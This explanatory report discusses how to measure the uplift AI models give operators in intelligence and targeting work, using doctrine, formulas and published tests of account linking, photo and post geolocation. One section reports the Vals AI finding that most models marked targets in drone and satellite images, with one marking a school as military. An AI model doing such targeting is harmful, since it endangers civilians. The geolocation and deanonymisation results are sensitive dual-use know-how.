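# Measuring how much AI raises a human operator's effectiveness in intelligence and targeting work

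## Targeting work and what counts as uplift

Uplift is the improvement in a person's performance on a task that comes from working with an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Much of the experimental work on it concerns biology, where governments and AI developers want to know whether a chatbot could help an untrained person make something dangerous. The same question arises in intelligence and military work. An analyst who has to find out who runs an anonymous account, or where someone took a photograph, can now ask a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text and, in current versions, images. Tests such as those in Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) suggest that models working alone do well on some of these tasks. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, does not claim to have measured uplift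 directly. Researchers have seldom tested the separate question of whether an analyst does better with the model than without it.

### What a targeter does

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the US military's targeting manual, defines targeting as selecting and prioritizing targets and matching a suitable response to each. It defines a target as an entity or object that performs a function for an adversary. NATO's counterpart, *AJP-3.9*, defines targets more broadly to include areas, structures and groups of people, including people whose attitudes a commander hopes to change by non-lethal means. The United States entered a formal reservation against this definition. Intelligence agencies also use the word "targeting" for work that may never lead to an attack. A CIA vacancy notice (2025) describes Targeting Officers as the staff who identify people, relationships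 and organisations with access to information the agency needs.

All these uses involve finding, identifying and locating people, objects or places, whether for surveillance, further intelligence collection or attack. The operator is the person who does this work, with or without an AI model. Much of it happens at a desk. According to DoD Cyber Exchange's *Joint Targeting Analyst*, a US Defense Department role description, a targeting analyst builds and maintains an electronic folder on each target, presents candidate targets to other agencies for vetting and writes up the damage after an attack.

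For targets that come up in the course of current operations, US doctrine divides the work into six steps:

- *Find*: sensors or analysts detect something that may be a target, and staff decide whether it deserves a closer look.
- *Fix*: analysts confirm what or who it is, establish its position as exactly as an engagement would require, and estimate how long the opportunity will last.
- *Track*: they keep the target under observation. If they lose it, they go back to *fix* and sometimes to *find*.
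- *Target*: commanders and their staff check the case against the law of war and the rules of engagement, estimate the harm to bystanders, choose a means and decide whether to act.
- *Engage*: a unit carries out the order.
- *Assess*: analysts judge the effect and recommend whether to act again.

Staff may repeat the steps or run several at once, and the crew of an aircraft with both sensors and weapons may complete all six. *Find*, *fix*, *track* and *assess* rely on surveillance and reconnaissance, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, while *target* and *engage* rely on staff labour, forces and decisions. A model that reads posts or interprets photographs mainly affects *find* and *fix*. Even a large gain in those two steps would not show whether anyone could make good decisions based on the result, or act on it at all.

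In a simple case of *find*, police know of an anonymous account that offers stolen antiquities for sale. An analyst compares it with accounts on other platforms and concludes that the same dealer runs it and an account under her own name. In a simple case of *fix*, the dealer posts a picture of a crate in a courtyard, without location data, and the analyst identifies the town and then the street.

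Sources differ on where *find* ends and *fix* begins. Anthropic counts identifying a person as part of *find* and uses *fix* only for place and time, whereas in US doctrine positive identification is a product of *fix*. Anyone who compares scores on "find" tasks has to check which division the testers used.

### Dual use

The skills used in the antiquities case are dual-use, meaning they serve both peaceful and hostile purposes, and the people who use them need not be spies or soldiers. A reporter works out where a video of a bombing was filmed before publishing it, and a mountain rescue team does the same with the last picture a missing walker sent home. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026), a review of 74 studies, counts government, law enforcement and private security among the employers of open-source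 analysts, who draw intelligence from publicly or commercially available information. Civilian and intelligence employers also recruit from some of the same fields. The CIA's advertisement for an *Open Source Targeter*, a post that involves internet research for covert operations, lists journalism and library science among the preferred degrees.

Since 2017 Europol, the European Union's police agency, has published censored fragments of child abuse images and asked the public to identify objects or places in them. Australia launched its own version in 2021, according to *About Stop Child Abuse*, a page by ACCCE, the country's police centre against child exploitation. By January 2020 Europol had received more than 24,000 tips, which led to ten victims being identified and two offenders prosecuted, according to *Creating Impact* (2020) by the open-source investigators at Bellingcat. That is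 more than 2,400 tips to sift for each victim identified.

A dual-use model that helps people work out where photographs were taken may help a rescuer and a stalker equally, so measuring its uplift does not by itself measure harm. Anthropic argues that much of people's protection from this kind of scrutiny comes from its cost, and only part from secrecy, because the data are often online or for sale but the skilled labour to search and combine them has been expensive. If that is right, a model that saves time could increase the risk of harm even where it does not improve accuracy.

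### Three conditions, two formulas

Measuring what a model adds requires results on the same task under three conditions. In the model-alone condition, the model attempts the task without human intervention, and its score measures its capability on that task. In the unassisted condition, an operator works with ordinary tools, such as web search and mapping software, but no AI model. In the assisted condition, the same kind of operator works with those tools and the model.

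The unassisted condition is hard to define. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capability, notes that control groups in safety studies often have basic internet access. That access can take many forms, and a search engine may now return AI-written summaries. In the trial with biology novices reported in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), the control group searched in a mode that excludes these summaries.

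The model-alone score holds only for the task that produced it. Palmieri and colleagues contrast two tests from cybersecurity. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 91.25% of multiple-choice questions correctly, while 30 human experts averaged 72.24%. Other researchers based a test on the workflow of threat analysts, who sort incoming material, search further and write a report. None of the models in that test characterised complex threat actors or wrote reports to a standard acceptable to analysts.

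Write H for the operator's unassisted score, M for the score of the model alone and T for the score of the operator with the model. Then:

uplift = T − H

complementarity = T − max(H, M)

where max(H, M) is the larger of the two scores. Uplift shows whether the operator gained from the model. Complementarity shows whether combining the two was worthwhile, since a negative value means that either the operator or the model would have scored higher alone.

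If the operator is at least as good as the model, uplift and complementarity are equal. If the model is better, complementarity equals uplift minus the model's lead, M − H. Complementarity can therefore never exceed uplift, and an operator using a much better model can score far higher than they would alone but far lower than the model would alone. When operators can choose among several models, the researcher must also decide which score to use as M. On one of the tests that Zhang and colleagues used, assisted novices scored 0.413 and the models alone averaged 0.411. Complementarity is barely positive if M is that average, and would be negative if M were the score of any clearly better model.

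The vocabulary varies widely. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) uses "human augmentation" for positive uplift and "human-AI synergy" for positive complementarity. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists several meanings of "uplift". Researchers at RAND, a US research institute, include any rise in human performance that comes from access to AI. The UK's AI Safety Institute applies the term to harmful tasks and bad actors. OpenAI has used it for the improvement of one model version over another, with no human operator in the comparison. The word also suggests a gain, whereas a "treatment effect" in experimental science can be positive or negative. When uplift is calculated as performance with the model minus performance without it, it is negative if the operator did worse with the model.

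Some researchers report a ratio instead of a difference, and the type of ratio matters. Zhang and colleagues describe novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate than novices without them. After statistical adjustment, the accuracies were just over 17% with models and about 5% without, a difference of some 12 points and a ratio of roughly 3.5. The 4.16 figure is a ratio of odds (the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one), which is always higher than the ratio of percentages when accuracy improves.

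### A worked example

Take a set of photographs, and let the score be the share that someone places in the right town. The figures are invented.

| | Unassisted | Model alone | Assisted | Uplift (points) | Complementarity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 40% | 70% | 55% | +15 | −15 |
| Expert | 80% | 70% | 82% | +2 | +2 |

The model is the same in both rows, but it raises the novice's score by 15 points and the expert's by only 2. The novice would have scored higher still by submitting the model's answers unread, whereas the expert and the model together scored higher than either alone. Even with the model, the novice scored 25 points below the unaided expert. None of these results can be worked out from the model's 70% score alone.

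Experiments with real participants show a similar spread. Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, recruited 225 online workers for three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, naming birds and labelling satellite images. Some workers saw the output of a mock AI with its accuracy fixed at 73% in every task. According to figures from Vaccaro and colleagues, people alone got 55% of the reviews right and people with the AI got 69%, an uplift of 14 points and a complementarity of −4. On the birds, the figures were 81% and 90%, so uplift and complementarity were both +9. On the satellite images, the task closest to intelligence work, unassisted workers were already right about 90% of the time, and Cabrera and colleagues found no significant difference between the conditions. On the reviews and birds, only workers who also saw notes on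 the kinds of case where the AI tended to fail did significantly better overall than those without AI.

Across the wider literature, people with AI usually do better than people alone (positive uplift) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (negative complementarity). Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023 and found an uplift of 0.64 and a complementarity of −0.23, measured in Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores in units of their standard deviation. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, updated the analysis for generative AI only and found an uplift of 0.53 and a complementarity of −0.35. The new uplift estimate rests on 1,955 comparisons, but the complementarity estimate rests on only 171 because few experimenters had tested the AI by itself. AI agents selected and coded the studies, with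 small checks by the researchers. Results differed so much between studies that neither average is a safe guide to any particular task, such as placing photographs.

### Precision, recall and false alarms

A single percentage suits a task with one right answer per case, but in many *find* tasks the operator searches a pool and flags some of the items. Suppose 100 accounts are under review and 10 belong to the person sought. An unassisted operator flags 8 accounts, 6 of them correctly. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that are right, here 6 of 8, or 75%. Recall is the share of the person's accounts that the operator flagged, here 6 of 10, or 60%. The 2 wrongly flagged accounts are false alarms. Since 90 accounts belong to other people, the false-alarm rate is 2 in 90, or about 2%.

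With a model, the same operator flags 15 accounts, 9 of them correctly. Recall rises to 90%, but precision falls to 60%, with 6 false alarms. Whether that counts as uplift depends on the measure. Evaluators often combine precision (P) and recall (R) into their harmonic mean, the F1 score, which is 2PR/(P + R). Anthropic used F1 for its account-linking test. In the example, F1 rises modestly from 67% to 72%, which doesn't show that false alarms tripled. A journalist can discard six wrong leads after a few phone calls. But if the list goes to people who detain or attack those on it, each false alarm may lead them to harm someone with no connection to the case.

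For *fix* tasks, a natural score is the distance between the answer and the true location. A lower score is better, so uplift is the unassisted error minus the assisted error.

Uplift is also harder to measure in work with several steps, as trials in biology have already shown. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a randomized trial in a physical laboratory, exploratory analyses indicated that models helped novices start tasks and get further through the protocols, even where they did not raise the share who finished in the time allowed. Whether such a result counts as uplift depends on whether the trial measures completion or progress through the steps. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues for recording success at several well-defined points instead of giving a single verdict on whether uplift occurred.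 A targeting trial faces the same choice, since an operator may identify the right person but never locate them.

### Novices who gain a skill, experts who do more

Uplift can mean that a model lets a novice do what only experts could do before, or that it lets an organisation that already employs experts get through more work. Anthropic thinks its results point to both kinds, in that groups with few resources would gain expertise they lacked and states would get around a shortage of analysts. Evidence for one kind of uplift does little to support a claim about the other.

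A trial of the claim about novices needs participants who lack the skill and a standard set by people who have it. A gain alone is not enough, as the invented novice shows. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices with models outscored experts without them on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of hard questions about laboratory virology. The assisted novices scored 0.277, compared with 0.222 for the experts and 0.051 for unassisted novices. On a comparable test in molecular biology, the experts stayed ahead, at 0.325 against 0.253 for assisted novices. Models alone scored 0.492 on that test, which puts the complementarity at about −0.24. Only ten people were in the group that took the written tests, and the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so their scores are probably not the best that experts can do.

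To replace an expert, a novice also needs some sense of which answers to trust. In the same trial, participants who said they were 100% confident were right about 45% of the time with models and about 35% without. In targeting, a novice with that record would pass on wrong names and places while feeling certain they were right.

Testing the claim about organisations requires trained analysts as participants and a measure of output, such as the number of cases completed correctly per hour at an error rate the organisation would accept. Suppose the model not only raises the accuracy of the expert in the table from 80% to 82% but also cuts the time for each photograph from an hour to half an hour. In an eight-hour day, the expert now handles 16 photographs instead of 8 and places about 13 correctly instead of 6 or 7. An experimenter who recorded only accuracy would miss this doubling of output.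 Wrong answers also increase, from between one and two a day to nearly three. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) repeats a claim about volume in this sense, that a 20-person team using the Maven Smart System, a US military decision-support system, did targeting work that took 2,000 people in 2003.

Sorting participants into novices and experts is complicated because someone can be skilled at a task but unfamiliar with AI, or the reverse. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* calls for researchers to define the population by both task skill and familiarity with AI. Zhang and colleagues' participants all described themselves as novices in biology, but some had experience evaluating language models and writing prompts for them.

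## Tests of models working alone

On 10 September 2026 Anthropic published three tests of intelligence targeting, one each on social media accounts, photographs and what people write online. In all three a model works without an operator, so the tests measure M, the model-alone score, but not H or T, the operator's scores without and with the model. Anthropic tested four of its Claude models (Mythos Preview, Mythos 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) and open-weight models from Chinese developers, which anyone can download and run outside the developer's control.

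### Linking accounts and classifying people

The account test covers two parts of *find*. A model receives content from WhatsApp, Telegram, Instagram and Facebook and must identify which accounts belong to the same person. It must also sort the people behind the accounts into those who would interest an investigator, their close associates, and people who are not directly relevant.

Anthropic used a model to generate the content for two protest movements, one in Mexico City and one in Kolkata. The movements and the people in them are fictional. Anthropic built 200 tasks from this material and rated 68 easy, 68 medium and 64 hard, depending on factors such as the number of accounts and how little evidence connected them. It scored both parts by F1, which combines precision and recall but lies closer to the lower of the two. A model with 90% recall and 50% precision scores 64%, where an ordinary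 average would give 70%. Using F1 keeps a model from scoring well by linking every account to every other.

Mythos Preview was the best at linking accounts. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, did about as well as the leading models on the easy and medium tasks but fell behind on the hard ones, where the data were noisier and the people of interest took more care to avoid detection. The classification scores were closer together, with Mythos Preview first, Sonnet 5 last, and Kimi K3 roughly level with Mythos 5 and Opus 5. Anthropic regards these results as evidence of how the models differ, not of how well they would perform in realistic settings, because the generated posts are repetitive and sound artificial.

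No person attempted the tasks, and the only human figure is an estimate of time. The median task contains about 37,000 words. Anthropic says an analyst would need about 2.5 hours to read that much and far longer to analyse it systematically, whereas Mythos Preview took about 11 minutes on average to produce a complete assessment. Reading 37,000 words in 2.5 hours means reading about 247 words a minute, so the estimate is the length of the text divided by an ordinary reading speed. The ratio of nearly 14 to 1 between the two times doesn't measure accuracy. Nobody knows how many links an analyst would have found in 2.5 hours, or how many false ones they would have made.

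The ratio is also a poor guide to the time an operator would save. An analyst with search software would save time by not reading every message in order, but would need extra time to think about what they found. An operator with the model would need more than 11 minutes, because someone has to check the proposed links before acting on them. If they checked by reading all 37,000 words, they would save no reading time.

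### Locating photographs

The photo test falls under *fix*. Anthropic showed the models 6,000 photographs from Flickr, a photo-sharing site, and asked where each one came from. The photographs had precise coordinates attached, which Anthropic hid from the models and used as the answers. The models had no search engine or other tools. Anthropic balanced the sample by continent and removed images that nobody could place, such as drawings and extreme close-ups. It also tested the models on photographs from after their knowledge cutoff, to check that they were not just recalling pictures from their training data, and found a similar distribution of results.

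| Model | Median error | Placed within 1 km |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 37.0 km | 23.7% |
| Mythos 5 | 47.2 km | 23.1% |
| Opus 5 | 181 km | 18.0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 9.9% |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 385 km | 16.7% |

Kimi K3, the open-weight model, has the same median error as Sonnet 5, but it placed about 1.7 times as many photographs within 1 km of their true locations, close to Opus 5's share. For an operator who needs to identify a street, the share within 1 km matters more than the median. Even Mythos Preview missed by more than 1 km on over three-quarters of the photographs.

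Anthropic attributes the gap between Opus 5 and the two Mythos models to the Mythos models' better knowledge of the world and better vision. In one example, Mythos 5 correctly placed a pub called the Stags Head in Cape Town. Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 were misled by a more famous pub of that name in New Zealand and answered Wellington and Melbourne, respectively. An operator with mapping software might have caught the mistake by comparing the two pubs, but the test was not designed to show that.

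### What the GeoGuessr figures stand for

Anthropic has no human baseline for these photographs, so as a proxy it uses results from GeoGuessr, an online game in which players see a Google Street View scene and mark on a map where they think it is. The data come from a 2023 paper by Haas, Skreta and colleagues. *PIGEON* describes a geolocation program that they built and entered in 458 multi-round matches against human players. Anthropic reports the players' median errors as 151 km in the Champion Division (the top 0.01%), 174 km in the Master Division and 1,714 km in the Gold Division. By these figures, both Mythos models beat the Champion players, Opus 5 is roughly level with the Master players, and Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3 fall between the Master and Gold players. Anthropic concludes that the best models are approaching superhuman capability at locating outdoor photographs.

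The two tasks differ in several ways, and the differences do not all favour the same side.

Players could look around and move along the street, while the models had a single still frame. When Haas and colleagues gave an early version of their program four images covering a full 360-degree view instead of one image, its median error fell from 131.1 km to 60.8 km. If people benefit in a similar way, the players would have done worse on single photographs, and the comparison understates the models' ability relative to theirs. Looking around may help more than moving. In *GeoGuesser Bench*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested models that could rotate, zoom and move through Street View scenes. Most of the models scored higher when they could not move, largely because they stopped running out of steps. The researchers did not test this with people.

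GeoGuessr rounds get harder as a match goes on. Haas and colleagues say this is why their program made larger errors in the matches than on a separate set of 5,000 Street View locations, where its median error was about 44 km. The rising difficulty must have increased the players' errors too. The Flickr set did not get harder in this way, and Anthropic had already removed the impossible images. Both differences make the models look better against the players than they would on equally hard images.

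It is unclear whether the difference in image type favours the model or the GeoGuessr players. Flickr photographs vary more than Street View scenes and often show no road, which probably makes them harder to locate. But people tend to photograph the same places. Haas and colleagues trained a second program on public photographs, mostly from Flickr, and checked how many test locations lay within 100 metres of a training image. The share was between 58% and 77% on four established photo benchmarks, compared with 8% on a set of Street View scenes. Large models may likewise have been trained on other pictures of the test locations. Anthropic's check with newer photographs rules out recall of the same picture but not familiarity with the same place. Such familiarity is a real capability, but the GeoGuessr players probably had less opportunity to use it.

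Champion players have practised on Street View, and some of what they have learned would be useless on a holiday snapshot, so they would probably lose part of their advantage on the Flickr photographs. In this respect the proxy overstates human performance. The players are also not analysts, so their scores do not show how an analyst would perform on either kind of image.

*Tools and time.* Players in a match have no time for research, whereas an operator in the unassisted condition has web search, mapping software and as long as the case allows. The models had no tools either, which makes the match a fairer test of knowledge. But H in the uplift formula is the score of an operator who has tools, and that operator's error could be well below 151 km. If so, the proxy exaggerates what a model could add. This is probably the most serious of the differences for estimating uplift.

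Nobody has measured how large these effects are for people, so the gap between 37 km and 151 km cannot show whether Mythos Preview would beat a champion on the same photographs, or by how much.

Mao and colleagues compared models and people on the same locations, using 42 rounds from the GeoGuessr World Cup finals of 2023 and 2024. A perfect guess earns 5,000 points, and the score falls with distance from the true location. Claude Opus 4.8, the best of 23 models, averaged 4,352 points, equivalent to an error of about 207 km. The better of the two finalists' guesses averaged 4,770, equivalent to about 70 km. Anthropic's Mythos models were not tested. The researchers call the human result "a reference point, not a matched comparison". The finalists had one minute and a map, while the models had up to 40 steps and no map. Taking the better of two guesses also gives a higher score than a single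 expert would get. Opus 4.8 scored 4,646 points when it could not move, which closes most of the gap with the finalists.

The human figure here is less than half the 151 km that Anthropic used. The two are not strictly comparable, because one is a distance converted from an average score and the other is a median. Even so, the choice of players and rounds can change whether a model counts as superhuman.

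*GeoGuesser Bench* also shows how much the score of a model working alone can depend on the test's rules. Nearly 46% of attempts at the championship rounds scored zero, mostly because the model ran out of steps or declined to guess. On 80 other locations, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 averaged 1,243 points overall but 4,324 on those it answered, which may have been the easier ones. An operator could have asked it for a best guess on the rest, so its overall score may understate its value as an assistant.

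Testers can collect human results on their own images. In *Evaluating Precise Geolocation Inference Capabilities of Vision Language Models* (2025), eight volunteers, including the authors, attempted images from the benchmark used to test the models. The volunteers had little or no GeoGuessr experience, so their results are a very different baseline from those of champions.

### Locating people from their posts

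For the text test, Anthropic used GeoText, a public collection of tweets from 2010 that includes coordinates and replaces user names with codes. Anthropic defined each user's home as the centre of the small area from which they sent the most tweets. This left 1,697 users with an identifiable home. The models received one week of each user's tweets and a restricted search tool, and had to say where the user lived.

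GeoText has been public for so long that a model might have memorised it, so Anthropic gave the models only the codes of 185 other users and asked where they lived. The models' median errors were between 800 and 2,000 km, worse than the 677 km from always guessing New York City. Software also blocked any search that contained a code or a passage copied from a post. These checks make simple recall unlikely, but they would not detect a model that recognised a post's wording without having memorised the accompanying code.

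On the real task, three of Anthropic's models had similar median errors: 20.1 km for Mythos Preview, 20.9 km for Mythos 5 and 21.7 km for Opus 5. Sonnet 5 had a larger error of 31.3 km. The open-weight models fell in between, at 26.4 km for Kimi K3 and 31.0 km for GLM 5.2. Kimi K3 used the search tool for only 57% of users, while the Claude models used it for more than 99%. Always guessing New York gave a median error of 727 km. This baseline is useful for checking that the models drew on the posts, but it doesn't measure how well a person reading them would do.

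A median error of 20 km typically means the right metropolitan area, not the right neighbourhood. At least one of the six models reliably placed 135 users, or 8%, within 1 km of home. Anthropic sorted these cases by what had given the user away:

- 95 users had mentioned a specific place, such as a campus building or a street.
- 17 had revealed their location only indirectly, through dialect or references to local life.
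- 23 were probably lucky guesses, in which the model named the centre of a city and the user happened to live nearby.

Without the lucky guesses, the number falls to 112, or 6.6% of users. That includes every user placed by at least one of the six models, so a single model's rate may be lower.

The test has no human comparison, but the breakdown suggests where uplift might lie. A person with a search engine could probably find many of the 95 users who had named a specific place, so a model might mainly save time on them. A model is more likely to improve accuracy on the 17 users who gave only indirect clues, at least when the operator does not know the area. Only a test with operators could show whether either gain exists.

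Anthropic suspects that its privacy restrictions lowered the scores, and that models with unrestricted search and several rounds of investigation would do better. It also found that models regularly tried to identify the user, although this did not always help. In one case, two models found the right metropolitan area for the user's family but placed the user 87 to 95 km from home.

### Scarce experts and the floor argument

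Anthropic states at the top of its post that models could do some military and intelligence tasks that historically only scarce, highly trained experts could do. It acknowledges in its conclusion that "we do not measure uplift directly". These statements are compatible because what a model can do alone is different from what a person gains by using it. But supporting a claim that models match experts requires a record of how experts perform on the same tasks, and no expert attempted any of the three intelligence tests. Anthropic's separate reports of people misusing its models show that those people found the models worth using, but not how much better they did with them.

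In another group of tests, models wrote and revised flight software for a simulated drone. In the easiest setting of one test, software by Opus 5 hit a parked vehicle on 80% of launches, compared with 15% for Kimi K3 and 5% for Sonnet 5. No human engineer attempted the task. The models had no internet access and a fixed number of test flights. Anthropic argues that these solo results are "a floor rather than a ceiling", because a motivated person would have more resources and a human partner could correct many of the mistakes that held the weaker models back.

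This is plausible as a claim about capability, but extra resources do not always raise a model's score. When Mao and colleagues gave 13 models web search, only 7 improved on the championship rounds and 4 on the other locations. Gemini 3.5 Flash used its steps searching and scored zero on all 42 championship rounds.

A model's score when working alone, M, sets a lower limit on uplift only if the operator's unassisted score, H, is also known. If an operator with a model always does at least as well as the model alone, the assisted score, T, is at least M, and uplift, T − H, is at least M − H. In the worked example with invented figures, the model placed 70% of photographs correctly and the unassisted expert 80%, so the limit guarantees only that the expert's uplift is no worse than −10 points. For the novice, who scored 40% alone, it would guarantee a gain of at least 30 points.

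But the novice in that example ended up at 55%, below the model, and so gained only 15 points. The assumption that T is at least M fails whenever people overrule correct answers often enough, and in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, people with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The assumption is safer for the drone software than for intelligence work. A human partner can see at once in a simulator whether a new version of the software performs better, and can discard a change that makes it worse. An operator who overrules a model's answer about an account or a photograph may never find out whether the answer was correct.

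The intelligence tests also leave out some difficulties of real cases. Anthropic invented the accounts, removed photographs whose location no one could identify, and excluded Twitter users whose home location was unclear. A model might score lower on an analyst's real cases, so the results are not a guaranteed minimum even for the model's capability.

### Willingness to mark targets

A model's willingness to do a task is separate from its ability to do it well. *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026), by the US AI evaluation firm Vals AI, examines willingness. The firm tested models in three settings in November 2026. In one, models marked targets in drone images, mostly from a computer-generated battlefield with soldiers, civilians, journalists and medics. In another, they reported whether people were visible from a drone and then saw the results of the strikes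 that followed. In the third, they marked and ranked targets in real satellite images of Minab, Iran, where a school stands beside a military complex.

Most models complied. According to NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, Kimi K3.1 Pro marked at least one target in 79% of responses to plain requests about the drone images. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so in 78%, Claude Opus 5.5 in 71% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 36%. Refusals varied with how the testers framed the request.

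These percentages do not measure skill, since a model that marked every object in every image would score 100%. Vals AI acknowledges that it did not set out to test how accurately the models picked targets, whether their choices were lawful in war, or how they would perform in actual US military procedures. The Minab results show how hard it is to separate willingness from ability in such a test. Opus 5.5 marked the school as a military target in 22 of 32 attempts, but OpenAI's models never did so on a plain request, according to NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests*, a syndicated Bloomberg report. Opus 5.5 may have failed to recognise the school, or recognised it and marked it anyway. An Anthropic spokesperson told Bloomberg that the evaluation assessed image recognition rather than competence in real military operations, while Vals AI describes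 it as a study of willingness to play a narrow role in a weapons system.

Vals AI built the battlefield scenes, so it should know where it put each soldier and civilian. It could use those positions to calculate precision and recall, and the drone test would then measure model capability. Measuring uplift would also require operators to search the same images with and without a model. The model's willingness to comply would affect the results of such a trial. An operator whose model refuses works unassisted, and one whose model readily marks ambulances may do worse than an operator with no model.

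### Planning and military knowledge

Other tests cover work that comes after *find* and *fix*, or that supports targeting only indirectly. *Mil-SCORE* (Palnitkar, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can answer questions about a military plan. Experts in military operations and geospatial analysis wrote more than 100 questions about a single training scenario, which includes 50 maps and a long operation order. Some questions require one fact from one source, while others require the model to combine maps, data and text. A few describe missions that cannot succeed, to test whether the model detects this.

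On 60 selected questions, GPT-4o answered 58.3% correctly, Gemini 2.5 Flash 51.7%, Claude Haiku 4.5 26.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 21.7%. The ranking reflects the test's limit of 10 steps more than ability in military planning. Palnitkar and colleagues explain that GPT-4o opened the documents immediately, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used up steps describing their plans. GPT-4o did better on the most complex questions (75%) than on the simplest (40%), because models often tried to answer the simple ones without opening the files. All four models are older than those in Anthropic's tests. Experts supplied the reference answers, but Palnitkar and colleagues report no results for officers answering the questions under the same conditions, so the scores cannot be compared with a human baseline.

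*Can AI Pass the US Army War College?* (Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton, 2026) uses a more direct human standard. Faculty at the college, which educates senior officers, gave four models the oral examination that students take after their core courses. The models answered aloud, and examiners asked impromptu follow-up questions, as they would with a student. The examiners graded the use of course concepts, strategic thinking and communication. All four models passed. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 3.98 on a scale that runs to 4.33, ChatGPT 5.2 and Grok 4.2 each averaged 3.38, and Gemini 3.1 averaged 3.28.

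Six of the eight examiners rated the AI systems' overall performance as average or better compared with graduating students. No students took part, so the examiners were comparing the models with students they remembered. All of them also knew they were examining AI, and Boyce and colleagues suggest that future examiners grade anonymous transcripts. In a normal examination, students know the 12 possible opening questions in advance and have taken the courses, while the models had no course materials. On the other hand, some of the models' sessions lasted only about 15 minutes, and examiners noticed that Gemini's and Grok's answers got worse as a session went on.

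Boyce and colleagues conclude that the models showed strategic knowledge at the level the examination measures, but not the judgement that military work requires. Students take the examination after months of study and discussion, so the college can treat a pass as a sign of what an officer has learned. It cannot draw the same conclusion from a model's pass, which also does not show whether an officer who consulted the model would make better decisions.

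## Why a model's score does not predict the operator's gain

A tester who measures a model alone writes the question, selects the data and scores the model's answer. When an operator uses the same model, the operator writes the question and selects the data, then decides whether to believe the answer. Any of the operator's choices can make the assisted score, T, higher or lower than the model-alone score, M.

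### From the question to the decision

Suppose the analyst in the antiquities case gives a model the dealer's photograph of a crate in a courtyard. If she asks which country the courtyard is in, she may get a correct answer that is too vague to use, even though the model could have named the town. If she asks whether the town is Palermo, she may nudge the model towards agreeing. She can also get more from the model than a fixed test question would, for instance by asking for a best guess when it declines to answer.

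The operator also decides what to show the model, and she may leave out an earlier message from the dealer because she does not see that it matters. But she may also have information the model cannot get, such as what a customs officer told a colleague last week. Such private knowledge is one of the best reasons to expect an operator with a model to beat the model alone. A test that gives both the same file excludes this knowledge.

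Then she has to read the reply. If it lists three towns with reasons for each, she may choose the first when the right one is second. She may also ignore the reply altogether. Researchers at the Australian Army Research Centre observed people in realistic simulations of decisions about lethal force. The results suggested that people sometimes give an AI system's data no consideration, contrary to what most researchers in the field assume.

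Finally, the operator accepts, changes or rejects the answer. A change adds value if, for example, she keeps the right town and corrects the street. How well she judges the answer depends partly on whether it is easier to check than to find. She can compare a named street with a map in minutes. If a model infers someone's home city from their dialect, an operator who does not know the dialect has little to check the answer against.

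Much of a model's knowledge can be lost before it reaches the operator's decision. In an Oxford trial by Bean and colleagues, members of the public used language models to make medical decisions, and the models alone did far better than the people using them. The models evidently had the knowledge, so it must have been lost between the user's first question and final decision. These participants resemble novices in a targeting trial more than trained analysts, who would probably ask better questions and recognise more of the correct answers.

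### An accept-or-reject example

The last step is the easiest to put into numbers. Suppose a model places 80% of a set of photographs correctly and an operator working alone places 50%. With the model's answer in front of them, the operator accepts 70% of the right answers and rejects 40% of the wrong ones. After any rejection, the operator works out an answer unaided and is right half the time. Out of 100 photographs:

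- The model is right on 80. The operator accepts 56 of these answers and rejects 24, then gets 12 of the 24 right anyway.
- The model is wrong on 20. The operator accepts 12 of these answers and rejects 8, then gets 4 of the 8 right.

The team scores 56 + 12 + 4 = 72%. Uplift is 22 points, but complementarity is −8 points because the model alone would have scored 80%. By intervening, the operator corrected the model's errors on 4 photographs and introduced errors on 12.

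Write *a* for the share of right answers the operator accepts, *r* for the share of wrong answers they reject, and *q* for how often they are right after a rejection. The difference between the team and the model is then:

T − M = (1 − M) × r × q − M × (1 − a) × (1 − q)

The first term covers the model's wrong answers that the operator corrects, and the second covers its right answers that the operator replaces with wrong ones. When the model is usually right, M is much larger than 1 − M, so a small tendency to reject right answers can cancel out the benefit of being good at spotting wrong ones. The table keeps the model at 80% and the unassisted operator at 50%, and varies only how the operator treats the model's answers.

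| How the operator treats the answers | Accepts right answers | Rejects wrong answers | Team score | Uplift (points) | Complementarity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 70% | 40% | 72% | +22 | −8 |
| Accepts everything | 100% | 0% | 80% | +30 | 0 |
| Catches every error | 70% | 100% | 78% | +28 | −2 |
| Rejects rarely and selectively | 95% | 60% | 84% | +34 | +4 |

The operator who catches every error still scores below the model, and below an operator who accepts everything unread, because they also reject 24 right answers. This calculation assumes that the operator answers for every photograph, but an analyst can often set a case aside. If the operator in the first row dropped every photograph whose answer they rejected, they would pass on 56 right answers and 12 wrong ones. The operator who accepts everything would pass on 20 wrong answers. When a false identification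 does far more harm than a missing one, the cautious operator may be the better choice despite the lower score.

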